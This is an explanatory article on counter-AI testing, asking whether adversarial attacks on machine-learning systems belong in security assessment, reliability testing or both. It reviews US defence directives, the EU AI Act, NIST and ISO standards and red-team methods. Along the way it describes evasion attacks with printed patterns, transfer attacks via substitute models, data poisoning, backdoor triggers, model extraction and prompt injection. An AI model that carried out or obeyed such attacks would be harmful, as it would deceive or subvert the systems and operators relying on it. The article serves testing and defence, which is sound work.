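# Counter-AI testing: whether adversarial attacks belong in security assessment, reliability testing or both

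## What counter-AI testing is and why its place is disputed

Counter-AI testing means attacking one's own AI system as an opponent would, to learn how it behaves when someone tries to fool, corrupt or exploit it. Most of the discussion comes from United States defence, where the armed services test equipment before they field it. Testing organisations usually separate security assessment from reliability testing, and they have not settled which should cover these attacks.

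Suppose a small drone uses a camera and a machine-learning model trained to detect vehicles to find an opponent's trucks. The opponent ties tarpaulins printed with a coloured pattern over the truck roofs, and the model stops reporting the trucks. A former leader of the CIA's digital transformation described nearly this case in a 2025 essay for The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, and wrote that it "requires no hacking whatsoever".

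The essay's drone is imaginary, but researchers have studied the technique. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, trace it to 2017, when T. B. Brown and colleagues showed that a large enough sticker with a colourful pattern could defeat an image classifier, both digitally and in the physical world. Others then extended the idea to object detectors, the kind of model on the drone. Earlier attacks had slightly changed every pixel of an image, which is hard to do in the field because an opponent can rarely inject noise into someone else's sensor. A tarpaulin avoids this problem, but it might not work from a given height, in dust or at an angle. RAND's researchers want the US Department of Defense to judge such attacks by their operational feasibility.

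Suppose that it does work, and the drone flies over a convoy and reports an empty road. Who should have tested for that?

### The attacks

The tarpaulin is an adversarial attack: an input, a training example or a series of queries deliberately chosen to make a model fail or reveal information. It is an evasion attack, the kind that alters what a deployed model perceives so that its output is wrong. The attacker doesn't change the model and may not even need a copy of it. *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022), a US Army briefing, describes a trial with two face-recognition models that had different architectures and separate training pictures. One represented the deployed system and the other a substitute the attacker could use to develop the attack. The testers computed small changes to photographs that made the substitute fail, then gave the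 altered photographs to the "deployed" model. Its matching got substantially worse across 100,000 image pairs. The conditions favoured the attacker, since both models had learned from parts of the same dataset and the testers altered pixels directly rather than painting a physical object.

A poisoning attack corrupts training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Against the drone, an opponent might seed public imagery with mislabelled trucks, or park decoys where the drone will photograph them for its next round of training. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) describes gradual "boiling frog" attacks on models that keep learning from live data, in which the attacker makes the data a little stranger each time but never strange enough to raise an alert.

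Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. The drone might find every truck except those with an orange square on the bonnet. A test on held-back pictures will reveal poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, but it will miss a backdoor unless one of the pictures contains the trigger. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies report on Air Force testing, describes testing against all possible triggers as intractable.

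Other attacks extract information from a model. An attacker who sends it many inputs and records the outputs can reconstruct some of its training data (model inversion) or build a working copy. An opponent who shoots down a drone and recovers the hardware could do this at leisure, then use the copy to design a better tarpaulin. Nothing malfunctions during such an attack, and the model may answer every query correctly.

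Prompt injection is specific to language models. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though its operator had written them. It can work because the model receives the operator's instructions and the outside text as one stream of words. A language model that combined the vehicle detector's reports with captured documents would be vulnerable to prompt injection, although the detector itself reads no text.

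### Two kinds of test

Reliability testing estimates how often a system performs its function under stated conditions for a stated time. Testers begin with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions they expect the system to meet in use, such as the share of flights over desert, over forest or at dusk. They fly the drone over a sample of vehicles and conditions drawn from that profile and count how many vehicles it finds. They report a rate, such as 930 trucks found out of 1,000, with a margin of error, and a single miss means little. Testers may also measure natural robustness, which is how well performance holds up under changes that aren't deliberate, such as fog, sensor noise or new terrain.

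Security assessors try to find out what a capable attacker could make a system do, and how. They write down a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can reach, and what resources they have. Then a red team, a group that plays the attacker, looks for weaknesses. A single attack that works is enough evidence of a weakness. For example, a tarpaulin that hides a truck from a drone counts as a finding no matter how many uncovered trucks the drone found that week. The assessors report a list of weaknesses and judge how serious each one is. If the red team finds none, this shows only that those particular people found none in the time they had.

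Security testers also report numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated threat model and budget. Adversarial robustness is how well performance holds up under changes an attacker chooses within stated limits, such as a pattern no bigger than the truck's roof. These figures depend heavily on who is attacking, even though they look like reliability figures. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can succeed where an off-the-shelf one fails, so a low success rate may mean either that the model is strong or that the tester made too little effort.

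The two verdicts can differ widely. Suppose ten of the thousand trucks wear the tarpaulin and the drone misses all ten. The detection rate falls from 93 per cent to about 92, a change that a reliability tester could easily put down to chance. But the opponent decides which ten trucks get the tarpaulins. Shipp and colleagues raised the same difficulty for cyber defence, where they saw a need to understand when adversarial risk is best measured by a percentage and when by a single rare catastrophe.

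US defence also divides testing by stage. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check whether it meets its requirements. The U.S. Department of Defense's guidebook for this stage, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls for measurements that inform both the system's developers and the people working out how to use it, partly to avoid costly rework. In operational testing, typical military users operate the system in realistic conditions, and testers judge whether it is fit for its mission.

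Operational testers mainly judge a system's effectiveness, suitability and survivability, and also its lethality where that applies. The definitions below come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). Effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. Suitability is the degree to which the unit can keep the system going satisfactorily in the field. It covers about fifteen considerations, including reliability, maintainability, training and the effects of the natural environment. An older Pentagon draft, *Sub-Area 5.2* (2008), tied suitability to a low overall failure rate. Survivability is the degree to which the system and its users can survive an engagement by a threat, such as a missile or a non-kinetic threat like a cyberattack, and resume the mission.

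### How the tarpaulin gets through

The cyber testers probe the drone's radio link, its ground station and the way it receives software updates, and they find no way in. The reliability testers fly it over a thousand trucks in sun and haze and record 93 per cent. Both groups are right, because nobody will break into a computer and no component will fail under the conditions the testers expected. The camera will deliver a sharp picture of the convoy, and the processor will run the model exactly as its developers built it. The drone will also survive, in the sense that it will fly home undamaged.

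The mission fails, so effectiveness is the quality most clearly at stake. But an effectiveness trial will reveal the problem only if whoever plays the opponent thinks to bring a good tarpaulin. Making one takes machine-learning skills that a unit used to playing enemy infantry is unlikely to have.

The National Academies committee described the gap in terms of the attack surface, the points where an attacker can try to enter a system, affect it or extract data from it. The committee wrote that an adversary who alters the scene in front of the sensor attacks the system "without going through the traditional attack surface". Official definitions can leave the same gap. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) places "counter-AI techniques" under survivability and lethality testing, but its glossary defines security as resistance to intentional, unauthorized acts. That definition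 may not include an opponent covering his own trucks, since he needs no authorisation to do so. Developers may not fill the gap either. According to Bastian, most of those who think about resilience at all consider expected input but not hostile input.

Offices also draw the line between security and reliability testing in different places. In his slides for a January 2021 panel, Greg Zacharias, chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, listed cybersecurity and reliability as separate areas of focus on one slide and warned on another that adversarial attacks call for a wider scope of testing (ARLIS, *Should You Rely on That AI?*, 2021). *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, puts reliability and security together under systems integration testing, and puts performance "against realistic adversaries"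 under operational testing. *AI Red Teaming*, from the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, treats red teaming as a subset of a broader testing framework commonly used to test software reliability.

### Where the term comes from

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, was using the word "counter-AI" by May 2019. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019) lists what makes AI "robust or trusted", and describes security as "dealing with malicious or counter-AI technology". The list has a separate entry for verification and validation, described as making sure that results are provably correct under adversarial conditions, so adversaries fall under both entries. That January, the preface to another study from the laboratory, *Artificial Intelligence* (Martinez, Malyska and colleagues, 2019), had used "adversarial AI" for much the same threat. By September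 the two terms were interchangeable, at least in speech. *Cyber Ops to Gain Speed, Accuracy From AI* (Vergun, 2019) reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, spoke of "counter, or adversarial AI" and of the need for a red-team approach.

The term "counter-AI" is still used loosely. Bastian applies it to defences and assessments as well as attacks. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, uses it to mean beating an opponent whose own AI is very good. For testing, the term is most useful in its narrow sense of deliberate action by an opponent to degrade, deceive or exploit an AI system.

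People have listed robustness and security separately for about as long as they have used the term "counter-AI". Shipp and colleagues were writing for the Adversarial AI Working Group, a forum for the US defence department and intelligence agencies. Its founders chose three initial topics: "AI Trusted Robustness", "AI System Security", and the vulnerabilities of different model architectures. The first covered the overlap between trustworthy AI and resistance to attack. The second covered defence of the whole engineering pipeline, from data collection to deployment, because most research was protecting only the model. The founders thought that methods for assessing the security of AI models had not been studied enough, and they saw red teams, penetration tests and audits as patterns to follow.

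That was a division of research work, though, and the group did not ask which testing organisation should handle an attack like the tarpaulin. No one person seems to have originated that question. It comes up whenever a programme budgets separately for security and reliability and an opponent can fool its model.

### The National Academies report and four positions

The fullest treatment of the problem in US defence testing is the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems* (2023), which contains the chapter on technical risks. The National Academies are private, nonprofit bodies that advise the US government on science. The Air Force's 96th Test Wing and Air Force Materiel Command asked for the study to learn whether the Air Force Test Center could test AI rigorously under operational conditions and against realistic threats. May Casterline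 of NVIDIA and Thomas Longstaff of Carnegie Mellon University chaired the committee, whose members came from universities, defence contractors and other firms and included Shanahan, who had retired by then.

One of the committee's three tasks was to consider examples of "AI corruption". The phrase has no standard meaning, so the members defined it to include both deliberate and unintentional causes, such as a server break-in or heavy rain on a sensor. In discussing secure models, they also used "robustness" to cover variation whether or not an adversary causes it. This breadth makes sense if the concern is whether the mission succeeds, but it leaves open who should test for what, and readers can find support in the chapter for four different positions.

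One position is that adversarial attacks belong in security assessment, because an intelligent attacker is behind them and, in the committee's view, strong cyber defence is the first line of defence against many and probably most of them. A second is that they belong in reliability testing, because a detector that misses trucks under tarpaulins is failing in wartime conditions, and ordinary performance tests can reveal an attack that pushes results below the required level. A third is that they belong in both, because red teams discover attacks and testers measure their effects. The committee thought this called for "a very close relationship" between the two groups. A fourth is that testers should work only on attacks an adversary could carry out. Much published research assumes unimpeded access to the model, and the committee thought attacks that need such access were unlikely to be practical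 against fielded Air Force systems with ordinary protections.

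## Where current rules place adversarial attacks

Officials wrote most of today's rules on AI testing after adversarial attacks had become well known, but the rules classify the attacks differently. A US directive on autonomous weapons treats enemy deception as one of many causes of failure. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI groups it with missiles and cyberattacks, and the European Union's AI Act lists it under cybersecurity. Whether a rule covers a drone that misses trucks under printed tarpaulins often depends on how the rule defines its terms.

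### Autonomous weapons

U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both must undergo realistic developmental and operational testing that gives sufficient confidence they will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A patterned tarpaulin is cheap and easy to tie on, so it would seem to count as such a countermeasure if the pattern works in the field.

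In 2012 DoD wrote only of "adaptive adversaries", and it added the words about countermeasures in the 2023 revision. Paul Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noticed that the same revision lowered the standard of proof. Testing no longer had to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected, only to "provide sufficient confidence". The softer wording is more accurate for adversarial attacks, since no set of trials can ensure that a weapon will work as expected against an opponent who studies it and tries something new.

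The definition of failure matters more for counter-AI testing than the general language about adversaries. A failure is any degradation or loss of intended functionality, and the listed causes include human error, software bugs, cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys. If a system misses a target because the enemy covered it with a tarpaulin, a tester who follows this definition must still count the miss as a failure.

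Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that testing has assessed reliability, effectiveness and suitability "under realistic conditions, including possible adversary actions". Few official texts link enemy action to reliability so directly. A weapon needs a new review if the countermeasures DoD expects change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

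The directive's section on testing is less unified. It requires repeated cyber testing, under a separate instruction, to verify that a weapon can survive in contested cyberspace. A different item requires tests to show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". The directive names adversarial attacks only in its part on design, which obliges the armed services to build AI that can resist them. What the AI testers check therefore depends on the design requirements. If the requirements for a targeting model include dust and fog but not printed patterns, the model could pass the robustness item without being tested against such a pattern. Someone could object that the testing section opens by repeating the phrase about adaptive adversaries. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data, which would help after an opponent finds a pattern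 that works.

The directive applies to all of DoD, and its testing requirements apply whether or not the Pentagon's operational test office oversees the programme. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing section.

The directive's largest gap is that it excludes unarmed platforms. It does not apply to a drone that only looks for trucks, even if the drone's report determines where artillery fires. The directive is also mainly concerned with unintended engagements, meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. A pattern that makes a bus look like a truck could cause an unintended engagement, but one that hides a truck mostly harms the mission. The definition includes mission success only as a condition, so that a weapon can't reduce its failures by never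 engaging anything. It is also unclear which weapons need senior review. Only autonomous weapons face it, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points to a lack of agreement on what that term means.

### Operational testing of AI-enabled systems

Manual 5000.101, in force since 9 December 2024, does apply to the drone, because it covers AI-enabled systems whether or not they carry weapons. Its strongest provision on attacks is in the part on live-fire testing, which is named for shooting at equipment to see what survives but now includes cyber and electronic attack. The U.S. Department of Defense requires these tests to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction", and requires testers to consider how the data, the model and the sensors enlarge the attack surface.

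The manual refers live-fire testers to DoD's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) for procedures. That companion manual replaced older memoranda, including those on cyber vulnerability and electromagnetic effects. Attacks on models are thus now grouped with tests that cyber and electronic-warfare specialists already run.

Other parts of Manual 5000.101 also cover attacks. Testers who examine the model by itself "may" track its performance and security in the presence of adversarial attacks, but they must test the model inside the complete system. A programme could therefore skip the inexpensive attacks on the bare model and first encounter hostile input in a live-fire event, when a fix is likely to cost much more.

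Another passage lists "robustness against adversarial inputs" with accuracy, precision and recall as examples of measures of model performance. Plans for both operational and live-fire testing must account for conditions that push a system outside its expected limits, such as "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning". In these passages, an attack is one more condition that affects performance, much as in Directive 3000.09.

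So the manual gives attacks a place in performance testing as well as security testing. It requires them in survivability testing, makes them optional for the bare model, and says they may be part of ordinary performance measurement. Operational testers judge effectiveness "while taking into consideration survivability and lethality effects", so the tarpaulin result from the live-fire report ought to affect their judgment of mission effectiveness. But the manual doesn't specify how much a successful attack should count against it.

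The manual leaves much else to the test team. It sets no maximum attack success rate and no minimum effort for the attackers, and it doesn't require a written threat model for the AI. The glossary has no entry for "counter-AI techniques". It defines "extraction" as using AI to retrieve information or features from data, which describes ordinary data analysis, not an opponent copying a captured model.

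The rules on test data have a similar gap. The independent test dataset, which developers never see, must contain examples unlike the training data and allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs", but the requirements don't mention hostile inputs. A team could comply with that clause without including a single patterned truck in the dataset.

The manual is more helpful on access, because it requires programme managers to give the test organisations the model's training data and technical specifications. A red team needs such material to build a strong attack. The manual also requires the team that plans the tests to include experts in AI or autonomy, but it does not require anyone on that team to have attacked a model.

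The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature. The rules therefore cover neither a language model that summarises captured documents nor prompt injection.

### Guidance for developmental testers

Developmental testers have guidance but no comparable duty. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes its contents as the testing community's current consensus, subject to revision. It says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because models are sensitive to small changes in input. Evasion attacks exploit the same sensitivity, and as the guidebook frames it, the problem exists whether an enemy or the weather changes the input.

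The guidebook's contents page has no heading for adversarial attacks or cybersecurity, so a test team has to look for advice on attacks under other subjects. It does have headings for formal methods (mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour), simulation, certification and the test frameworks of the Pentagon's AI office. Later releases are due to cover generative AI and reinforcement learning more fully.

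Seven months later a companion volume, DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), gave attacks a more visible place. Its opening pages list adversarial testing among the methods for planning and running tests, alongside continuous testing and runtime assurance, which monitors a system while it operates. The guidebook is still guidance, so a programme manager who is short of money can leave adversarial testing until the live-fire stage without breaking a rule.

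DoD's catalogue of job roles comes closer to assigning the work to someone. Task 5919, "Test AI tools against adversarial attacks in operationally realistic environments", is a core task of the AI Test & Evaluation Specialist, whose job is to check that AI is robust, resilient and secure, among other qualities. The role belongs to the data and AI part of the workforce, and the entry lists no other role for the task. The catalogue therefore gives the attacks to an AI tester rather than a cyber specialist, whereas Manual 5000.101 puts the compulsory attacks in live-fire testing, beside cyber survivability. The two can be reconciled if the specialist joins the live-fire team, though a job description does not oblige any programme to hire one.

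### Who is left to check the tests

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, issued Manual 5000.101, but the armed services' own test agencies run the trials. DOT&E approves their plans for major programmes and for others on its oversight list, so if a live-fire plan for an AI system contained no evasion attack, DOT&E would be best placed to send it back.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions that were redundant or that no statute required, and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, lists the authorised civilian posts by unit:

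| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The columns add up to 89, 30 and 45, but other accounts start from a higher figure. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), two Democratic critics of the cuts cite the same audit for a fall from 126 posts to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) put the loss at nearly 100 posts, which fits the letter's figure. On either count, the office lost at least about two-thirds of its civilian posts.

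For counter-AI testing, the partial recovery matters as much as the cut because it has been uneven. Cyber assessment is back to nine of its ten posts, while air warfare has six of 14 and land warfare five of 19. DOT&E therefore has nearly as many civilian posts as before for attacks on models if they count as a cyber matter, but the work falls to units with less than half their former posts if it counts as part of testing whether a drone can find trucks. Staffing levels now favour treating the attacks as a security matter, though nobody appears to have planned it this way.

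Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the gap lasted roughly two months, and the reorganisation ended all contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the research centre that managed the data.

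DOT&E also oversees fewer programmes. Its list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, DoD's faster purchasing route. Directive 3000.09 still requires armed systems outside DOT&E's oversight to be tested against adaptive adversaries, but they lose the independent check on whether that testing was done well.

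The Pentagon defends the cuts as a saving, which the order put at more than $300 million a year. Staff interviewed by GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though GAO's published findings do not tie the cuts to a particular faulty weapon. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that DOT&E has taken its public annual reports off its website, which will make it harder for outsiders to judge the effect of the cuts. Congress has pushed back through section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties.

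DoW's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a new manual that DoD issued under its new name, the Department of War, took effect on 25 February and sets binding procedures for cyber testing during development. It draws on Instruction 5000.89, which also governs the cyber testing of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. Those who test AI during development still have guidebooks rather than binding procedures.

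Directive 3000.09 refers designers planning for cyber survivability to the manual of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the Pentagon's process for setting requirements. A new process replaced that system in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The directive measures an AI's robustness against its design requirements, so whether that measure covers adversarial attacks depends largely on whether the new process leads anyone to write them into the requirements.

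In a separate audit, GAO made 13 recommendations for revising test policy, including involving testers earlier. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the August letter, the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of them.

### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not apply to the drone. It would apply to similar technology used, for example, in a safety component of a city's traffic management, which the Act classes as high-risk.

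Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it covers robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Backup plans are one way to achieve this. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

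Under the AI Act, a driver who covers his own van with a pattern that a traffic camera can't recognise might not count as an unauthorised party, just as an opponent covering his own trucks may fall outside the Pentagon's definition of security. The problem is smaller under the AI Act, because paragraph 5 explicitly mentions adversarial examples and a court would probably interpret the general wording accordingly.

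In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read paragraph 4 as covering natural robustness and paragraph 5 as covering adversarial robustness. Their legal division is clear, but a "robustness report" that an engineer gives a lawyer may cover either paragraph or both.

The Act's provisions on measurement fit the first kind better. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but does not mention cybersecurity in that clause. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined in advance. A detection rate over a thousand vehicles fits that requirement well, but a red team's discovery of one pattern that always works fits only if somebody first decides how to turn it into a probability.

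The Act also does not prescribe an attack or an amount of effort, and the choice of software alone can change the result. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 implementations of evasion attacks on nine neural networks, giving each the same computing budget. It scored each attack by how close it came to the best result that all the attacks together achieved. On one standard set of images, a well-known attack scored 90.9 per cent in one software library's version and 26 per cent in another's. The versions differed in details such as the number of restarts. A provider that used the weaker version could report in good faith that its model resists attack.

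Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one standard for accuracy and robustness and another for cybersecurity, which keeps the division in Article 15. Standards are voluntary, but once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to comply. If neither standard specifies how to combine the two kinds of result, most providers will have little reason to combine them.

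Under the Act's original timetable, Article 15 would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct adversarial testing and ensure adequate cybersecurity, but it contains no matching duty on robustness.

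### Definitions from NIST and ISO

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) that many companies use. Its list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI has separate entries for "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient". The framework places robustness under the first and lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and model theft under the second as common security concerns. The two categories overlap, however, because the framework also relates resilience to robustness and extends resilience to adversarial use of a model. An organisation that follows the framework will evaluate both characteristics, but it does not have to use the same test for both.

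NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev and colleagues, is a taxonomy of attacks and defences. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of learning at which they occur. These are elements of a threat model, and the listed goals, such as disrupting a system's availability or violating its integrity, come from computer security. A red team can use the taxonomy to describe what it did, but the taxonomy does not set a pass mark or specify which office should do the testing.

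Many of the underlying definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and they tend to place adversarial attacks under reliability. ISO/IEC 22989, its vocabulary for AI, defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results, and robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". Taken literally, that includes adversarial attacks, and no system could meet it. A related ISO document, which NIST uses, has the weaker wording "under a variety of circumstances", which leaves the tester to choose the circumstances. ISO/IEC 25059, a standard on the quality of AI systems, goes further and makes robustness a component of reliability.

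An organisation could follow ISO's quality model and classify adversarial robustness under reliability, or follow NIST's framework and classify adversarial examples under security. Both documents are voluntary, and either choice is defensible from the documents' wording.

### Road vehicles

Carmakers have worked with a similar division for longer, and theirs spans three standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when low sun makes a camera misread a road sign. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity and has engineers analyse threats and possible attack routes.

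Suppose someone puts a sticker on a stop sign and the car reads it as a speed limit. No component has malfunctioned, so ISO 26262 is a poor fit. The failure looks just like the ones in ISO 21448, since the camera works and the model is inadequate, but that standard excludes cybersecurity threats. That leaves ISO/SAE 21434, whose users mostly think about the car's networks and electronic components, neither of which the sticker touches. A manufacturer can still cover the case if it thinks to list the sign as a route of attack in its threat analysis, as a careful one will.

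The standards are voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 makes a certified system for managing cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicles in the countries that apply it. The EU has required such a system for all new vehicles since July 2024. Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to these vehicles, because the Act leaves them to the EU's rules on vehicle approval.

### The texts compared

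| Text | Where it places adversarial attacks | Binding? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Directive 3000.09 | Realistic developmental and operational testing, with cyber testing as a separate item | Yes, within DoD | Excludes unarmed platforms; AI robustness depends on the design requirements |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Survivability (live-fire) testing; also a possible measure of model performance | Yes, within DoD | Attacks on the bare model are optional; no threat model or pass mark; excludes generative AI |
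| DoD guidebook on AI-enabled systems | No section of its own | No | Leaves attacks to the judgement of the test team |
| DoD guidebook on autonomous systems | Developmental testing, as one method among several | No | A programme can postpone the work |
| DoD workforce task 5919 | The job of an AI test specialist | Defines a role, not a duty to test | No programme has to hire the specialist |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Cybersecurity, apart from errors and faults | Yes, from the date its high-risk duties apply | No test method; the measurement clause omits cybersecurity |
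| Draft European standards | Cybersecurity, in a separate document from robustness | No, but compliance can bring a legal presumption | Each document can leave the combined result to the other |
| NIST's framework and taxonomy | Security and resilience | No | No pass mark and no link to reliability tests |
| ISO/IEC 22989 and 25059 | Robustness, which 25059 makes part of reliability | No | "Any circumstances" is too broad to test |
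| Road-vehicle standards | Cybersecurity, apart from the two safety standards | Voluntary, though UN Regulation 155 binds on cybersecurity | Altered road signs can fall between safety and security |

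## The case for putting adversarial attacks in security assessment

The EU's AI Act places adversarial examples under cybersecurity. The best argument for doing so is that an attacker causes the failure deliberately and can adapt to defences. Fog and a patterned tarpaulin both lower a drone's detection rate, but an opponent had the tarpaulin printed for that purpose, using some knowledge of the drone's model. If engineers retrain the model to cope with both, the fog won't change in response, but the opponent may print a new pattern.

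To anticipate new adversarial patterns, testers need a threat model. Cyber red teams already work from one, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025). They model the goals, resources and methods of particular attackers, and they expect an attacker to go for the weakest point in a system, whether or not it involves AI. An opponent who wants to stop a drone from reporting a convoy could cover the vehicles with tarpaulins, jam the drone's radio link or steal a password for its ground station. A team that studies only the model will overlook the link and the password. Sinha and colleagues therefore want AI red teaming to develop as a branch of cyber red teaming, which has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

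NIST (2025) also separates attacks from accidents. Its taxonomy leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy.

Security engineers are also used to systems that nobody can test completely. In *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, Galinkin (2022) pointed out that proving a program correct is often a bigger job than writing it, so most developers never try. Instead, they review the design, model the threats, hire people to attack the program and prepare for flaws they missed. Galinkin proposed that AI developers do the same.

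### Starting from the break-in

The National Academies committee thought the most likely risks to a military AI system came through cyber access to its data, model, software or output. It recommended extending ordinary cybersecurity tests to include attacks on the AI component's availability, integrity and confidentiality, the standard categories of computer security. For the drone, testers might check availability by flooding the vehicle detector with data until it falls behind, integrity by trying to replace the model with an altered copy, and confidentiality by trying to steal the model or its training pictures. A cyber team could add all of these tests to its existing test plan.

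The committee reasoned that an AI component is software driven by data, so it shares much of its attack surface with other software. It judged that familiar threats, such as insiders and network flaws, often outweigh the new ones. For example, an opponent who can log in to the ground station and delete the drone's reports has little need to fool the drone with a tarpaulin.

The committee also warned that an adversary who sees the training and test data, without changing any of it, can use it to find ways of making the fielded system fail, even if the system worked properly in developmental and operational testing. Someone could break into a contractor's server, copy the drone's training pictures and use them years later to design a pattern. Reliability testers would have no reason to examine that server. This is probably the committee's best argument for giving the work to security testers,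 because it applies even to an attack that looks purely physical.

The committee was less convincing on "zero trust", an approach to network security in which every user, device and program must keep proving its identity. It wrote that zero trust, applied throughout a system's life, covers "much, if not all, of the AI attack surface", partly because the system would authenticate its sensors. But confirming that a picture came from the drone's own camera doesn't reveal whether someone has covered the trucks in it. In the same chapter, the committee acknowledged that an adversary can use camouflage against a system with strong cyber defences.

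### Weaknesses in a system that passes its tests

A system can meet every requirement and still be easy to attack. Smith (2023) distinguishes testing and evaluation from cyber assessment in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-security laboratory. Testing and evaluation involves comparing a system with its requirements and checking measurable quantities, while cyber assessment involves looking for vulnerabilities "even if specifications and requirements are met".

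Suppose a drone must find 90 per cent of vehicles in sun and haze to meet its requirements. It finds 93 per cent, so it passes. A security assessor can still report that a tarpaulin hides a truck from it, even though nobody thought of tarpaulins when writing the requirements.

However, Smith's contrast doesn't match the usual division between security and reliability. The slide lists a model's performance on real-world data under assessment, alongside its vulnerability to attack. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) describe the full method in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*. It also covers both, in three parts: attacks on the infrastructure around the model, attacks on the model itself, and an independent check of how well the model performs.

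The method adapts Sandia's existing procedure for red teams. The team and the system's owner first agree on a goal, a threat model and rules of engagement, and the owner rates the consequences that would matter most. The team must include specialists in machine learning and in attacks on it, and it must be independent of the developers so that members can report bad news without risking their careers. They study the documents before they touch the system. Then they look for the places where data enters the model and results leave it, which may involve finding the model within the system.

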